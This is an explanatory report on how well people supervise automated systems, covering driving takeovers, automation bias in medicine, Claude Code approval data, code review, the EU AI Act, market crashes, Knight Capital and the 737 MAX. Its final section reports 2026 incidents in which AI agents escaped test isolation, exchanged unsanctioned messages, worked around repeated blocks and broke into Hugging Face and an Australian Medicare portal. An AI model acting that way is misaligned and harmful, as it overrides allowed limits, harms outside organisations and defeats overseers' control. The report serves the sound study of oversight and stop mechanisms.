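### How long drivers take to resume control

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of drivers who had to take back control from an automated car. Drivers took 2.7 seconds on average, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 80 metres in 2.7 seconds and about 600 metres in 20 seconds.

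Drivers took over more slowly when they were holding a device or looking away from the road. They took over faster when the situation was urgent, when a sound or vibration warned them, and when they had already taken over once during the experiment.

These figures are probably too favourable for a car that fails without warning, since drivers in many of the experiments received a request to take over. They also measure how soon a driver acts, and a quick swerve can be the wrong response. Supervising an AI agent is often more like working in Bainbridge's control room than supervising a car. The manager may have to read much of what an agent has done in an hour of rewriting the shop's accounts before deciding whether to stop it.

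### Accepting a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence suggests it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct grade about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

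Experience therefore helped, but not enough. The researchers deliberately gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the 40 scans in the main part of the experiment, which is probably far more than any hospital would tolerate. The results show how much one bad suggestion can mislead a reader, but not how often this happens in practice.

In a trial that Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong advice from a language model misled doctors despite their training in AI literacy. All the doctors were trained, so the trial can't show whether training reduced the effect. Sánchez treats the evidence of harm from relying on AI as preliminary because it comes from single studies or studies with weak designs.

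People also reject good advice. In another trial in the review, doctors who could consult GPT-4, an older language model, scored 76 per cent on written cases, against 74 per cent for doctors who could not. The model alone scored 92 per cent. A person who reviews a machine's decisions can therefore make them worse, and an experiment that counts only the errors people let through will not measure this.

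### Whether supervisors lose their skills

Colonoscopy has provided a test of Bainbridge's claim that unused skills fade. Doctors use a camera to inspect the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI tools can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which such a tool raised the share of examinations where doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent.

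Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined how doctors performed without AI after they had become used to working with it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

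The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so another change that winter could explain part of the drop. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, although a drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

Three months also seems a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to lose a skill. They may have searched less carefully because they had come to expect a prompt. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, suggest that doctors shift their attention to other parts of the job when a tool reliably takes over one part. They consider this shift unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the tool is off or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed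 the study to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they used AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but the improvement almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had performed each examination.

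For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval includes a modest decline but excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69. The two studies also counted different things, and polyps of 5 millimetres or more may be harder to overlook than the small adenomas included in the Polish figures. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even report that trainees who learned with AI performed better later, but the study included only six doctors.

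Loss of skill is therefore plausible, but the evidence from colonoscopy is mixed. A hospital that measures its doctors' performance only while the AI is on could not detect such a loss. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice without it.

### Approving an agent's actions

Programmers were among the first people to supervise AI agents every day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each command or file change. This leads to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

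Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By their 750th session, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns (the stretches of work between starting and stopping), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

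The rise in interruptions among experienced users doesn't show that they catch dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). Anthropic suggests that experienced users are still monitoring the agent and step in when it matters. That may be true, but people who approve every step in advance also have less reason to interrupt.

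In a separate sample of customers' agents, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex. Fewer than one action in a hundred appeared irreversible. Claude itself made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see any human review that happened later.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent). They caught about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands.

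The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding their review to the classifier would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

The testers had little at stake because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. People would probably look harder at a command that could delete their own database. Anthropic also published these results to support making the classifier the default, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves.

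Its data on ordinary use suggest that people are more critical when asked a more meaningful question. Users approved 97 per cent of permission requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposed. Some rejections must reflect personal taste or changes of mind, but they show that users were not approving plans automatically.

### Code review after output doubled

On software teams, a programmer usually submits a finished change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it is merged into the shared code. In June 2025, the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

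Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company also had more active developers, so its total output rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The table uses the study's percentages to estimate how many changes of each kind the company handled for every 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
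|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19 | 260 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed and commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew ninefold. People approved about half of all pull requests without commenting, both before and after.

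The usual signs of trouble did not appear. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. These figures are reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. The automated reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or much of the lost human review may never have caught many faults.

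But a team reverts a change only after someone notices a fault. If the number of faults per change doubled while the chance of noticing each one halved, the revert rate would stay the same. The merge rate is even less informative, because lenient reviewers merge more. Neither figure covers undiscovered security holes or whether staff still understand their own software. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss such problems. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on its use.

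The reviewers do not seem to have trusted code more because AI wrote it. He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, and found that those labelled as AI-written were just as likely as the others to get a human review and drew about 9 per cent more comments. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that, in another sample, changes from four of five agents received more comments on average than human ones, although all five agents' changes were merged faster.

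Other projects review AI's work less thoroughly. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, where people reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did show traces, but this difference disappeared in an analysis weighted by contributor.

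People reviewed the smallest share of changes from "fleet operators", contributors who direct many agents. They reviewed less than 30 per cent of these changes, or about 40 per cent in repositories that were active throughout the study. However, they reviewed only about 50 per cent of this group's changes in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so some of the difference reflects who these contributors are and where they work.

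### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system safely. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

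Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

Hindustan Times describes two other initiatives from 2026. In June, the Reserve Bank of India published draft guidance under which financial firms would classify their models by autonomy and by the actions they can take. The firms would need human oversight and a way to override, suspend or deactivate a model, including a kill switch. In September, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister announced *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. They ask for international standards, compulsory testing before release and a legal ban on selling systems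 that fail safety and control tests. These measures would rely less on whoever supervises a system later, because they would keep unsafe systems off the market.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for. He argues that such rules can do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can buy a poor system, have an official sign off its decisions, and blame the official when something goes wrong. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that their proposed oversight works. The public could review both before the system goes into use.

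The experiments support Green's doubts about some parts of Article 14. Doctors who had learned about AI's weaknesses still followed its bad advice, so knowing about automation bias is not enough to prevent it. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command, although they were able to reject any command.

But people sometimes catch a machine's mistakes in real work. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff in Pennsylvania who decided which reports of child neglect to investigate. A software fault had given some families the wrong risk score. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They had other evidence, including the caller's account. Green's demand for evidence that oversight works therefore seems justified, but oversight does not always fail.

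### What improves supervision

The best evidence for selective review comes from a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 participants, which Sánchez describes. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software estimated the risk of cancer and sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. It also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and their reading workload was 44 per cent lower with AI. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group.

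That last result matters because a selective system can miss problems in the cases it sends for less scrutiny. Hospitals could check for this because missed cancers often become apparent later. A company that reviews only some of an agent's actions may never learn about harm from the others, so it also needs to review a random sample of those.

Displays can also reduce automation bias. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that make people think before they accept advice, for example by asking for their own decision first. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the AI's recommendation did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that chooses displays by customer satisfaction might reject them.

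The evidence on training is less clear. Drivers responded faster after a single practice takeover, but learning about AI's weaknesses did not stop doctors from following bad advice. Practising the task may help more than being told about the danger, and Bainbridge recommended such practice. Van de Sande and colleagues propose that endoscopists regularly practise without AI, which is sensible but still needs testing.

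### When a human in the loop adds control

The shop can test whether a clerk's review of refunds adds control by planting improper requests among the email agent's and comparing how many get through with and without her review.

Workload is the easiest condition to calculate. If the agent proposes 400 refunds a day and the clerk has one hour to review them, she can spend nine seconds on each. If she sees only 20, such as the 15 largest and five chosen at random from the rest, she has three minutes for each, enough to open the order and read the customer's message. The shop would still need a cap or an automatic check for the 380 she doesn't see.

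The time available also depends on what the agent is doing. Delaying a refund until tomorrow does little harm, so the clerk can review it before the shop pays it. If an agent changes prices every second, any human review is too slow, and the shop needs an automatic limit that stops the agent first. The clerk can then investigate and decide whether to restart it.

The clerk also needs information that the agent did not write. If she reads only its summary of a complaint, she will probably agree with whatever the summary implies. The staff in Pennsylvania could override a wrong score because they had other evidence about the family. To keep her skill, the clerk should settle some complaints without the agent's help every week, and the shop should record how well she does.

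A supervisor's authority has to include the freedom to say no without being penalised. At the company He and colleagues studied, management set a target for the number of merged changes, so every change a reviewer held back lowered the count. A clerk whose bonus depends on clearing the queue by five o'clock faces similar pressure, even if she has a stop button.

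## Control failures and recoveries in markets and aircraft

Stock exchanges have for years used automatic limits that act before a person could, and investigators have reconstructed failures of automated trading, sometimes to the second. Aircraft accidents provide a similar record. All of these systems acted faster than the people responsible for them, though none was an AI agent.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

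American share prices were already falling on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, because of the European debt crisis. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official report by staff of the two American market regulators, the crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. By 2:30 p.m. the value of standing offers to buy E-Minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

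Two minutes later, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to keep its sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and it finished in 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using both manual orders and programs that took account of price and time.

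High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very fast, probably bought many of the first contracts. They seldom hold more than a few thousand at once, so they soon began selling too.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The selling program starts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they have built up, and the E-Mini falls about 3% |
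| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 2:51 | The selling program finishes |

The resales increased trading volume, which made the program sell faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) describes this as positive feedback. A simple calculation shows how strong it could have become. If each contract the program sells leads to k contracts of trading within a minute, including the original sale, the program sells an extra 0.09k contracts in the next minute. If k is 5, its sales level off at a little under twice what they would have been without the feedback. If k is above about 11, they grow every minute until the program runs out of contracts. The program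 sold more as volume rose, as if higher volume meant the market could absorb more sales, but the high-frequency traders were mostly passing the same contracts around. In the 14 seconds before the pause, they traded about 135 contracts for each one they added to their holdings.

By then the price was falling about nine times as fast as it had between 2:41 and 2:44, and offers to buy were down to $58 million. There was no time for a committee to meet. During the five-second pause, some of the pressure to sell eased and more buyers appeared.

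The original seller's program kept selling after the pause. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 in the next six minutes, at about two and a half times its earlier average rate, while prices were rising. This suggests that the shortage of buyers mattered more than the program's sales alone. One event can't rule out that low prices would have brought buyers back without a pause, but the timing makes it likely that the pause helped.

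The trouble in individual shares was just beginning. Many trading firms had programs that paused automatically when prices moved too far. Each pause protected the firm that used it, but together the pauses left some shares with almost no buyers. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real and whether exchanges would later cancel trades. Some firms went back to trading by hand but could follow only some of the shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

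Some orders could be filled only at "stub quotes", placeholder prices at which nobody expected to trade, and shares traded for a penny or for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at least 60 per cent away from earlier prices. This undid much of the damage, but traders told the regulators that they were less willing to buy in a crisis when they didn't know which trades would stand.

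### The trading halts of 24 August 2015

After the flash crash, regulators introduced automatic halts for individual shares. By 2015 the rules set a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. If trading within the band was impossible for 15 seconds, the share's main exchange halted it for at least five minutes.

On 24 August 2015, American markets opened after heavy selling in Asia. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading halts that day, 1,058 of them in just 327 exchange-traded products. These products are mostly funds that hold a collection of shares and trade like a single share.

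A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other, which requires current prices for both. But the New York Stock Exchange opens trading in some shares partly by hand on turbulent days. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that the exchange had opened only 38 per cent of the S&P 500 companies listed there five minutes after trading began that day. Traders could not work out what a fund was worth while the shares it held weren't trading, as InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* explains.

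The halts also hindered the recovery. Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015) count 773 halts at the upper edge of the band and 505 at the lower edge, so more halts interrupted rising prices than falling ones. They work for BlackRock, which sells many such funds and has an interest in blaming the rules, but their figures add up to the SEC's total. When trading restarted after a halt, the exchange NYSE Arca also limited how far the price could move. Financial Advisor reports that this slowed the rebound, and The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* adds that many orders went unfilled.

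The rules required a 15-minute halt across the whole market if the S&P 500 fell 7 per cent, but the halt never began. A large fund that tracks the index fell 7.8 per cent. The published index fell only 5.2 per cent, probably because it was still using Friday's closing prices for shares that hadn't opened when the market was moving fastest.

The halts probably prolonged the disturbance, but they did not start it. A fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 index also swung sharply, although all its shares opened on time, and 80 per cent of exchange-traded products had no halts. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, by Gerig and Murphy, attributes the halts in funds to a surge in trading together with a withdrawal of buyers and sellers. That explains why the halts began, but not how they affected the recovery.

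This disorder arose partly because each correction hid information that other people needed, unlike oscillation, which comes from correcting too strongly. The ICI, the fund industry's association, thought the halts were sound but that exchanges needed a common procedure for restarting trade. The SEC amended the rules in January 2017, partly to fix halts that kept a price from recovering, according to Markets Media.

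### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a brokerage firm that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares, had no automatic stop on the system that failed, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the router and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight added a new feature that reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician installed the new code on only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

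The first warning came at 8:01 a.m., about an hour and a half before the market opened. An internal system began sending staff automatic emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the opening. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, orders for the new feature activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg no longer counted completed trades, so it kept trading. From 212 customer orders, the router made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

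Senior staff noticed a large position when the market opened, in an account with a limit of $2 million. If the unwanted positions grew steadily, they passed that limit in about one second. Exceeding the limit did not stop any orders. The monitoring screen gave no alarm, didn't show the limit, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account combined positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted ones came from.

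The technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which switched on Power Peg there too. They could have disconnected the router without finding the fault, but Knight had given them no clear guidance on when to do so.

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes. Suppose a needless disconnection would have cost Knight $1 million in lost business, while waiting ten minutes to confirm a real fault would have cost $100 million. Disconnecting at once would have been the better choice if the chance of a real fault was more than about 1 per cent. Staff are unlikely to work this out during an emergency, so a firm has to choose the threshold beforehand.

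Knight already had reason to do so, because in October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data when the market opened and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders. It also knew how to build an automatic stop, because some trading strategies in another part of the firm shut down when they exceeded their loss limits.

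### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic correction caused the danger. A program called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle, which can cause a stall. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that MCAS relied on a single such sensor, so one false reading could set it off.

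On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX with a faulty sensor crashed 13 minutes after take-off from Jakarta. All 189 people on board died, according to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed the following March after MCAS again acted on a false reading, and everyone on board died.

The pilots were supposed to correct MCAS's mistakes. They could raise the nose with a switch, or cut power to the motor MCAS was using. But if they only raised the nose, MCAS could push it down again, so they had to recognise the cause to stop the cycle.

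Boeing followed official guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Drivers in the takeover experiments needed almost three seconds on average, often after a request to take over, whereas the pilots had to work out what was wrong while several alarms went off.

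The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this problem in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). It was concerned that the crews did not respond as Boeing's safety assessment had assumed, and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed such assumptions without clear directions for checking them. The NTSB left any judgment of the pilots' actions to the accident investigators. The Indonesian investigation blamed a combination of design, training and maintenance.

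The day before the Lion Air crash, different pilots flying the same aircraft dealt with the same fault by cutting power to the motor, and they landed safely. They didn't log the full symptoms or the checklist they had used, so the next crew didn't learn of the fix. The investigators listed this omission among nine contributing factors.

Boeing's redesign of MCAS made recovery less dependent on a quick diagnosis. Air101 (2019) reports that the FAA's deputy head told Congress MCAS would compare two sensors and stay off if they differed by 5.5 degrees or more. It could also act only once unless the problem had been completely resolved. Two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which one is wrong. Switching MCAS off is still safe because pilots can fly the MAX by hand, unlike the X-29. If both sensors gave the same false reading, the one-activation limit would still give pilots a chance to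 make a lasting correction.

### What separated recovery from failure

| Case | What the automatic system acted on | What could stop the harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-Mini, 2010 | Trading volume | Exchange software | Price recovered after a five-second pause |
| Funds and shares, 2015 | Recent prices, separately for each one | Exchange software, separately for each one | Halts probably slowed the recovery |
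| Knight Capital, 2012 | Orders, without counting completed trades | Staff with no guidance on disconnecting | About 45 minutes of unwanted trades |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | One angle sensor | Pilots who first had to recognise the fault | Two fatal crashes |

Like an off switch, the five-second pause worked without anyone knowing the cause. The exchange only had to decide beforehand what kind of price movement was dangerous. Knight's technicians and the Lion Air pilots had to diagnose an unfamiliar fault while the harm continued. Practice might have helped them, but responding to the effect will usually stop the harm sooner than finding the cause first.

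In both cases, the main problem was that people lacked the knowledge to use their authority in time. The pilots were in command of their aircraft, and someone at Knight could presumably have disconnected the router. Automation bias doesn't explain much, since Knight's staff could see that something was wrong and the pilots fought the system from the start.

The halts of 2015 were also automatic, prepared in advance and fast, so those qualities aren't enough to make a halt work. People must still be able to see what is happening during a stop, and the restart needs as much planning as the stop. The scope of a halt also matters. In 2010 the exchange paused one contract that traders used to judge the whole market, whereas in 2015 the exchanges stopped hundreds of funds and shares at different times while related ones kept trading.

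These cases can't show how often automatic stops work, because investigators write long reports about disasters and a stop that prevents one may leave only a brief log entry.

### How far this applies to AI agents

The systems in these cases had narrow functions, and people knew beforehand what serious harm would look like, even when they didn't know what would cause it. An exchange can measure a falling price, but the shop has no such measure for misleading emails.

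None of the systems could plan. The selling program didn't try to avoid the exchange's pause, and MCAS could not stop the pilots from cutting its power. An AI agent that tried to get around a limit might split one large refund into several small ones, or finish the task through another account.

The flash crash may be more relevant to groups of AI agents, because it is a real case of the danger Großmann describes, in which systems that each work as intended cause harm together. The selling program followed its instructions, and the high-frequency traders' programs kept their holdings small, as usual.

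Knight also had no check that compared the orders leaving its router with those that had entered it, a simple check that would suit many AI agents. The shop could automatically stop its email agent whenever the agent pays more refunds than customers have requested. Nobody would need to understand the agent's reasoning first, but the check would miss an agent that paid the right number of refunds to the wrong people.

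## What the AI incidents and pauses of 2026 show about detecting and stopping

AI agents can look for a way around a limit, which Knight Capital's router could not do. In 2026, agents at several developers went beyond what their tasks allowed, and some reached computers belonging to other organisations. The developers later published when many of these events happened, often to the minute in OpenAI's case. These timelines give rough measurements of real control loops, including who noticed the problem, how long it took and what ended it.

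| Event | Detection | Correction | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI on 19 July | Hugging Face contained it by 16 July; OpenAI began stopping tests on 19 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July |
| OpenAI agent and the Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI by 12 August | Agency took the portal offline on 15 September | Australian government on 24 September |
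| Anthropic's tests, from April | Unknown | Unknown | Anthropic on 30 July |
| Google's test, May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| UK AI Security Institute's test runs, July | Alert on 28 July | Runs ended and isolated within an hour | Unknown |
| OpenAI research model, 20 September | Probably the same day | OpenAI stopped the run and paused training | OpenAI by 25 September |

"Unknown" marks dates that remain unconfirmed. Most of the other dates come from the organisations that ran the agents, which had an interest in how the timing looked.

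### An alert about something else

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that agents in these tests got out of their isolated environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI (2026) reports that Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents noticed the intrusion first and stopped it on the company's systems. Hugging Face published a notice on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe.

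OpenAI's own alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, six days after the break-in, when a monitoring tool picked up unusual activity inside its research systems. In its technical report, OpenAI says it had no sign at that point of a link to Hugging Face. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

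OpenAI took its first step to stop the tests about eight and a half days after the agents first obtained Hugging Face's internal data. The response to the alert took five and a half hours, less than 3 per cent of that time. Those hours mattered because the agents used them to gain more access to OpenAI's own systems, but even an instant response would have come far too late for Hugging Face.

### The signals before the break-in

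Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had earlier chances to act. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the hacking test. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

On 5 July, responders investigated why a service shared by many tests had failed, and found that agents had taken control of it. The responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the weaknesses they knew about. The tests restarted on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC agents were on the internet again.

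These signals look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. A large company gets many alerts, and most turn out to be unimportant. That is a fair defence of the decision in June, but a weaker one for July, when the company restarted the tests within two days even though responders had found a serious compromise. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. METR later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

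So the sensors worked at least three times. The control loop failed at the next stages, when people had to compare what they saw with what should have been happening and decide what to do. A second monitoring tool would not have helped much if its alerts had gone to people just as likely to let the test continue.

This account of the missed signals comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research reviewed the incident independently, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore didn't cover the signals of May and June or the response on 19 July. OpenAI's account is unflattering enough to be believable, but outsiders can't tell whether there were other signals.

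### Changing what happens in doubt

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of 30 minutes for issuing an alert after the company's monitoring system detects something worrying. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Under the old practice, the activity continued unless somebody made the case for stopping it.

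Knight's technicians lacked this kind of threshold. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. The company is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

A delay of one hour would satisfy the delay condition for anything that takes more than about 42 minutes to double. But the hour begins when the monitoring system flags the problem, and in July almost all the delay came before OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in. The new rule therefore depends on the detector flagging problems quickly. OpenAI says its current detector would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its detection with this incident in mind, so the next incident will be a harder test.

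### Medicare and the 89 days

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Services Australia, the government agency responsible for Medicare, runs the portal. Nobody stopped the agent, because nobody noticed the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from documents that the Australian government released on 23 November, and dates the breach to the early morning of 19 June, Australian time.

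| Stage | Time taken | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days | 61% |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency | At least 29 days | 33% |
| From the email to the agency taking the portal offline | 5.6 days | 6% |

The first stage ended only because the Hugging Face incident had led OpenAI to search its old records. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The agency that ran the portal had no working sensor for this kind of intrusion.

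Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had met repeated blocks and found a way around them, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Each block was also evidence of what the agent was doing, but that evidence reached nobody who could act on it. An agent that keeps trying after several refusals is easy to recognise. A shop could have its email agent stop automatically after, say, the third refused refund on the same order.

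OpenAI attributed the second stage to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A company has some reason to check before it tells a government about a break-in, but a late warning leaves a weakness open for anyone else to use, which is worse than an agency spending a few hours on a false alarm. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned to inform people even when it has only partial information.

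OpenAI's email went to a public inbox that the agency checked once a day. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the minister responsible admitted that the inbox could be better managed and that it attracted hoaxes. The agency's staff saw the email after a day and a half, spent the next working days confirming the weakness, and then took the portal offline. Albanese's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

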